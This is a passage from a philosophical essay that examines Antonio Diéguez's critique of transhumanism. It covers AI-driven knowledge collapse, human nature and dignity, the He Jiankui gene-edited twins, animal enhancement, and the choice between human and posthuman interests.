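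In Jot Down's *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?* (August 2026), Diéguez discusses a less dramatic danger, that AI could erode human knowledge. He presents a mathematical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. People normally learn general truths by working through particular cases. If an AI agent gives them excellent solutions to each case, they have less reason to look for the general explanation, and the knowledge a community shares may decline even while individual decisions improve. The AI would also get worse, since it needs human knowledge to learn from. In the extreme case, which the model's creators call "knowledge collapse", all human knowledge is eventually lost.

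The mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, but it does not establish whether people will really stop looking for explanations. Still, the danger it describes arises because the AI is accurate and useful, even if it is neither conscious nor hostile. This makes it a better reason for concern about AI than the film plots Diéguez dismissed in 2021.

### Does transhumanism work as an ideology?

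Diéguez's distrust of technology companies is part of his wider charge that transhumanism works as an ideology, whatever its supporters intend. In the 2020 article he argues that transhumanism favours some technological policies over others and distracts people from urgent problems with the technology they already have. He argues that it also comforts people who sense that they are losing control of technology and its effects on the planet, with the promise that humanity will soon control its own evolution.

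He thinks critics have paid too little attention to how transhumanism serves elites. The French thinker Bruno Latour wrote that since the 1980s the ruling classes have stopped trying to lead and have instead sought safety for themselves. Diéguez argues that transhumanism both justifies this attitude and hides it, by assuring the public that an escape for a few, whether to Mars or into a cyborg's body, will include them.

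In the 2026 essay Diéguez adds that wealthy people in Silicon Valley have bought luxurious shelters in case of a global collapse, and that fortified mansions in New Zealand are in fashion. The purchases are good evidence that some rich people are afraid, but someone can buy a shelter without having a view on posthumans. Diéguez is more cautious about the effects of the ideas themselves. He says that their social importance is still largely to be seen, but that they already help to justify spending on AI research rather than on other things. A study of how governments and companies set their budgets could test the claim about spending, but he does not cite one.

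As an example of a commercial interest, the 2020 article cites the growing pressure on medicines regulators to accept old age as a disease. That would let laboratories test anti-ageing treatments more easily and sell them sooner, in a potentially enormous market. Diéguez still calls the aim legitimate and sees good philosophical reasons for it, though it is controversial. Opponents say that ageing cannot be a disease because it is natural and universal. He replies that every disease is natural and that some, such as flu, are universal.

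By his own account, then, companies could profit from an idea that may well be correct. A financial interest in an idea is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, as Diéguez does with longevity, but it doesn't make the idea false. He is less careful with warnings about superintelligence. In a 2026 essay, he suspects that the executives who issue them are partly marketing their companies, because the warnings let them argue that only they can build a safe superintelligence and that regulation would slow them down. He asked Gemini, Google's AI system, about this and liked its answer that many may be sincerely frightened but that the rhetoric is also a powerful marketing tool. Whether the executives are motivated by fear or marketing doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Marketing also doesn't explain well the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the industry whom Diéguez discusses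 in the same essay, since Yudkowsky asked for the large AI laboratories to close.

The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois defends transhumanism as a form of humanism in *¿El transhumanismo es un humanismo?* (2016). In a passage quoted in Diéguez's 2020 article, he describes it as a new, open grand narrative that people write century by century. He says it offers hope without promising a final utopia, whether religious or secular. Diéguez agrees that it is a grand narrative but thinks it does promise a final utopia and offers very little hope. He replies that humanism accepted that people are finite and sought progress for all of them, while transhumanists would try to defeat death by leaving behind everything people have been.

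Diéguez and Hottois are each right about some transhumanists. Those who wait for the singularity to redeem humanity believe in a final utopia. Max More fits Hottois's description better, because he does not expect danger and struggle to end. Not every humanist accepted human limits as calmly as Diéguez implies. In the 1790s, the Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet expected better medicine and living conditions to keep lengthening human life, with no limit that anyone could specify.

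## If there is no fixed human nature, what should limit the changes people make?

Many people who want to limit enhancement appeal to human nature. They often hold that a fixed set of necessary and sufficient properties makes a being human, and that nobody should tamper with those properties. Philosophers call the first claim essentialism about human nature. In chapter 4 Diéguez argues that there is no such set, and in chapter 5 he argues that human dignity cannot justify a general ban on enhancement either. He still wants limits, so he needs another basis for them.

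### Why biology supplies no essence

According to Quer, Diéguez takes up Aristotle's definition of man as a rational and political animal, able to deliberate about right and wrong. People long used reason to set themselves apart from other animals. Now that machines seem to reason too, people point to human emotions instead. Diéguez thinks the boundaries separating humans from animals and from machines have both blurred. Great apes solve problems by making inferences much as humans do, and he supports proposals to treat some primates as non-human persons. Machines may be capable of creativity, and some have proposed giving them legal personality.

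This weakens essentialism less than it seems to. A combination of abilities can be unique even if each one occurs elsewhere. A trait can also be worth protecting without being unique. If gorillas turned out to be as compassionate as people, there would be just as much reason to object to a drug that made people callous.

The argument from evolution is stronger. For an evolutionary biologist, a species is a lineage whose members share a line of descent, so a person is human because they were born of human beings. A child who will never speak or reason is therefore human, and an alien with every typical human trait would not be. The genome cannot be the essence either, since it varies from person to person and changes over generations. Defining humans by descent does not help someone who wants to forbid gene editing, because the edited child of human parents is as human as any other.

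Diéguez considers two weaker concepts of human nature that other philosophers have proposed. Machery, in *Reconceptualizing human nature*, accepts that the traditional notion has failed and defends a "nomological" one, on which human nature consists of the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. Walking on two legs counts, although some people cannot walk. On the other concept, human nature is a cluster of properties, none of them individually necessary, that usually occur together because of common causes such as shared descent.

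Both concepts are compatible with biology, but they only describe people. Humans evolved bad backs and a capacity for cruelty as well as love for their children, so a trait isn't worth keeping just because it is widespread. Diéguez concludes, in a passage that Rosas Necoechea and Sánchez Muñoz quote, that the most viable strategy will be to evaluate enhancements case by case, and that this does not require an essentialist human nature.

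### Can an Aristotelian do better?

Alfredo Marcos agrees that enhancements should be judged one by one, but in *Bases filosóficas para una crítica al transhumanismo* (2018), a reply to Diéguez's earlier book, he argues that judging them requires a criterion. He thinks Ortega cannot supply one, because Ortega denies that man has a nature and so leaves nothing to measure changes against. He also thinks Diéguez rejected only a Platonic version of human nature, and that an Aristotelian version offers the best criterion available.

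Caro Plaza (2023) explains in *Valor metafísico de la naturaleza humana en Rosmini y Stein* that Marcos forms his concept of human nature from real, changing human beings and finds in it some guidance about how to act. He does not equate human nature with the biological species or a timeless essence. In *Filosofía de la naturaleza humana*, Marcos (2010) describes it as a unity of animal, social and rational aspects. In *Transhumanismo y cultura*, Marcos (2024) adds Aristotle's idea that good habits form a "second nature", which develops and respects the first. He contrasts this with transhumanist enhancement, which he defines as an attempt to overrun the limits that constitute a human being.

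Suppose a drug strengthens memory and an implant lets people see infrared light. Marcos can say that the drug develops a human capacity while the implant adds a foreign one. But Diéguez made much the same distinction without relying on Aristotle in 2014, when he asked for a fuller justification of wholly new capacities. The distinction also does little to show which changes to allow, since infrared vision could help a firefighter find people in smoke and a stronger memory could torment someone who has survived a war. To decide, people would have to ask how each change affects the lives of those who have it.

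Marcos and Pérez Marcos (2019), in *Caverna 2.0*, offer a better argument. A change is an improvement only by some standard, and people who go beyond human nature destroy the standard they would need to call the result better. This works well against replacing humanity altogether, since it is unclear for whom that would be an improvement, but it works less well against single changes. Someone whose migraines stop is better off by her own standard, and would be even if all humans had always had migraines.

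If human nature changes with evolution and history, Marcos needs to explain why editing should not be allowed to change it too. He could answer that some features must survive any change, but then he has to say which ones, and that brings him closer to the essentialism he wanted to avoid.

He is right, however, that "case by case" is a procedure and not a criterion. Diéguez does have criteria, but he scatters them. In the 2020 article he asks that an edit help the person exercise autonomy and not turn them into an instrument. He also wants improvements to be clear and widely agreed on. In chapter 1 he insists on safety. None of these criteria depends on what is natural. But he does not say what to do when they conflict, for example when a safe edit would help a child and most of the public opposes it.

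Quer complains that the chapter leaves out aspects of human nature beyond rationality and our genetic and evolutionary condition, but he does not name them. They could include the body and dependence on other people. In *La patologización de la condición humana*, Rodríguez Comellas (2026) objects that transhumanists treat the body as material for technical modification when it is an essential dimension of personal identity. Quer's complaint doesn't justify a general ban on enhancement, because a fuller description of human nature still wouldn't show that changing it is wrong. But it does expose a gap in Diéguez's alternative. Anyone who evaluates enhancements by their effect on human lives needs a fairly rich idea of what makes those lives go well, and reason and genes are a small part of it.

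### What dignity can and cannot forbid

Diéguez finds dignity even vaguer than human nature. Both sides of the euthanasia debate appeal to it, for instance. In chapter 5 he concentrates on Immanuel Kant, who distinguished things that have a price, and so can be replaced by an equivalent, from beings that have dignity and cannot be replaced. For Kant, rational beings have dignity because they are autonomous, meaning they can give themselves a moral law. Others must therefore never treat them merely as means. Diéguez thinks research on evolution and primates makes it hard to reserve this status for humans. Moreno Sarmiento notes that Diéguez also discusses the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who extends dignity to other animals because they too can flourish.

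Opponents of germline editing often connect dignity with the genome. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome says that it underlies the unity of the human family and the recognition of its members' dignity. Diéguez finds the connection odd, because dignity seems to transcend biology. Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas, the two thinkers he answers at most length, each give a reason for it. Fukuyama, an American political theorist, fears that editing could alter the biological basis of people's moral sense. Habermas fears a change in how humans understand themselves as a species. A person whose parents chose her genes might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of those who designed her.

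Diéguez replies that both focus on extreme cases, such as parents who pick traits on a whim, and neglect edits that would be safe and beneficial. He adds that a chosen gene doesn't fix the course of a life any more than an inherited one does. Nobody chooses the genes they are born with, and an edited child would be as free as anyone else to decide what to do with her genes.

The charge about extreme cases is not quite fair. Habermas accepted interventions against grave illness when the future person could be presumed to consent, and Fukuyama wanted regulators to separate therapy from enhancement. The reply about genes works against someone who thinks that editing removes free will, but Habermas was worried about a relationship between people. A daughter can argue with a father who makes her practise the piano, and eventually stop, but she cannot argue with a decision he built into her before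 she was born. His expectations may weigh on her even if the genes do very little. This is a serious objection to choosing musical talent, but hardly one to removing a fatal disease.

Diéguez also uses dignity to argue against the prohibitionists, writing that in some situations, refusing to use a safe technique would offend a person's dignity. In his 2020 article, he credits this idea to the German Ethics Council, which distinguished the dignity of the species from that of individuals. The point is sound if parents decline to edit when that is the only way to prevent a terrible disease. But "harm" describes the wrong just as well as "dignity" does, and if dignity is too vague a concept to support a ban, it can't support a duty to edit either.

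In *La dignidad humana frente al transhumanismo*, Morales Aguilera (2025) defends a larger role for dignity. She rejects Bostrom's proposal to extend dignity to posthumans and emphasises justice and the idea of life as a gift. She argues that humans are the only beings who can reflect on their own evolution. She does not defend nature as such. Her most useful evidence comes from research ethics, where the Nuremberg Code and the American Belmont Report responded to experiments in which researchers had abused people. She wants dignity to be central to the rules for new technologies as well.

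That history shows that dignity is more useful in practice than Diéguez thinks. It cannot settle which genes are sacred, but it does rule out researchers using a person as mere material, even for valuable results. The best-known experiment in germline editing went wrong by using people in this way.

### The edited twins

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV. He Jiankui used CRISPR to try to disable a gene called CCR5, which most strains of the virus need to enter cells. The girls did not need this protection at birth, because clinics can wash sperm to keep a father from passing on the virus. The edits also failed to give either girl the natural variant known to protect people, and one girl kept a working copy of the gene. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three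 years in prison.

In chapter 1, Diéguez argues that scientists condemned the experiment mainly because it was hasty and unsafe, not because they thought such editing immoral in itself. He has some evidence, since the two best-known appeals that followed asked for a moratorium, not a permanent ban. One appeared in *Nature* in March 2019. The other, an open letter to the US health secretary a month later, came from scientists who work on gene therapy. But in the passage Diéguez quotes, the signatories also say there is no ethical or social consensus, and they want the moratorium to last until people have dealt with those concerns too, so a safe technique alone would not have satisfied them.

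The expert reports that Diéguez cites against a total ban also show how case-by-case evaluation might work. The US National Academies accept only therapy, while Britain's Nuffield Council considers the future person's welfare and social justice. The Nuffield Council did not find the concept of dignity helpful, because what matters morally about people does not depend on a particular set of genetic variants. In 2019, the German Ethics Council argued that dignity belongs to persons, not to the germline, which natural processes and human actions constantly alter. It proposed a sliding scale on which objections become more plausible as a trait's causes become more complex and the reasons for changing it become less urgent.

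The Chinese experiment fails all of these tests, and we don't need a theory of human nature to see why. A safe version would be harder to judge. The twins had no disease, so the American rule would probably exclude them even if the edit worked perfectly. The Nuffield Council could allow the edit if it benefited the girls and did not disadvantage others. Diéguez thinks the line between therapy and enhancement is blurred. Resistance to infection is a good example, since vaccines also give healthy people protection they were not born with.

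In January 2025, a group that included Savulescu calculated in *Nature* that editing a fairly small number of variants in an embryo could, in theory, greatly reduce the risk of Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and other conditions that depend on many genes. On the German scale, such edits are among the most questionable because the causes are so complex. In May, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year an American company, Preventive, announced that it had raised about 30 million dollars to study whether heritable editing could be made safe. Safety was still the main obstacle, but private investors were now funding research to overcome it, which makes Diéguez's question about who decides, and with what democratic legitimacy, more urgent.

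### The danger of making something splendid

People already make many changes to animals that they only debate making to themselves. In chapter 6, Diéguez discusses genetically modified livestock and laboratory animals, animal cyborgs, pets made to order and attempts to bring back extinct species. He considers a change to an animal a genuine enhancement only if it benefits the animal as well as people. By this test, much of what breeders and companies do is not enhancement, and they sometimes deliberately worsen an animal to make it more useful.

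He also covers chimeras, organisms that contain cells from different species. *Quimeras macaco-humanas* (Lacadena, 2021) describes an experiment from the year Diéguez's book came out. Izpisúa and colleagues injected human stem cells into macaque embryos, grew the embryos outside the womb, and tracked what happened to the human cells.

Critics of such work often warn of Frankenstein's monster, a dangerous and repulsive creature that people would fear. Diéguez thinks biotechnologists may instead create animals so magnificent that people are captivated and want some biological or psychological bond with them. He calls this the Galatea syndrome, after the Greek myth in which the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his ivory statue, Galatea, and Aphrodite brings her to life. Diéguez expects the syndrome to make people treat animals even more as instruments. He asks whether it would be acceptable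 to change an animal so radically that its own species no longer recognised it.

The idea is speculative, but there are precedents. Breeders have given pugs flat, childlike faces that buyers adore, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. In April 2025 the company Colossal presented three white wolf pups as dire wolves, a species extinct for over ten thousand years. Many biologists pointed out that they were grey wolves with twenty genetic edits, but the public was enchanted. Admiration makes it seem ungrateful to ask whether someone should have made the creature, a question that disgust at least prompts. Similarly, if the first enhanced children are healthy and beautiful, few people may ask what risks their parents took to have them.

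### What does it mean to choose the human?

Diéguez denies that people can look to human nature to decide what to preserve. Yet he says, in a passage Echeverría quotes, that people will have to choose between working for the human and working for the posthuman. Working for the posthuman, he says, will at some point mean working against the human, or at best without regard to human interests. This raises the question of what he thinks people would be choosing.

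He cannot mean the lineage, because if parents edited their children generation after generation, the resulting posthumans would still descend from humans, just as people today do. He also cannot mean the traits that humans typically share, since he has argued that these only describe people.

Ortega's view that man has a history instead of a nature looks more promising, because a history can be worth continuing, but it does not clearly exclude posthumans. Diéguez reports that their supporters expect them to inherit human culture, and posthumans who remembered human history would be part of it. In the 2014 article he explains Ortega's thesis with a comparison from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, in which biology describes the hardware and the same hardware can run countless cultural programs. The comparison fits history so far, when the hardware barely changed, but it gives no guidance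 to people who can redesign the hardware.

One could still derive a norm from Ortega. If humans are beings who have to invent their own lives, a change that took this ability away would be a loss, however clever or contented it made them. This would rule out breeding docile workers, for example. But the norm protects freedom more than it protects humanity, since posthumans might invent their lives as freely as anyone.

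The most charitable reading relies on Diéguez's phrase about human interests. Working for the human could mean working for the people who exist and for their descendants, which doesn't require an essence of humanity. The two kinds of work would then conflict whenever posthumans competed with people for power or resources, or when research meant to replace people took money from research that would help them. Such conflicts are likely but not inevitable, so Diéguez's position was more defensible in the 2020 article, where he called the final choice only highly probable.

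This reading leaves one problem with judging changes case by case. Suppose every generation accepts a few safe edits that parents and children both welcome. Each edit meets Diéguez's criteria and harms nobody's interests, but after a thousand years the edits have produced a new species. Diéguez could object to this outcome only by judging the changes together, and his criteria apply to each change separately. In the article, he says that whether heritable changes may ever go that far is one of the unanswered questions.

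Diéguez might do better to propose a political limit than a biological one. Regulators could refuse edits that would stop enhanced and unenhanced people from having children together or living as equals under the same laws. Their reason would be that a society split into two kinds of people is likely to treat one of them badly, and they wouldn't have to claim that the present species is sacred.
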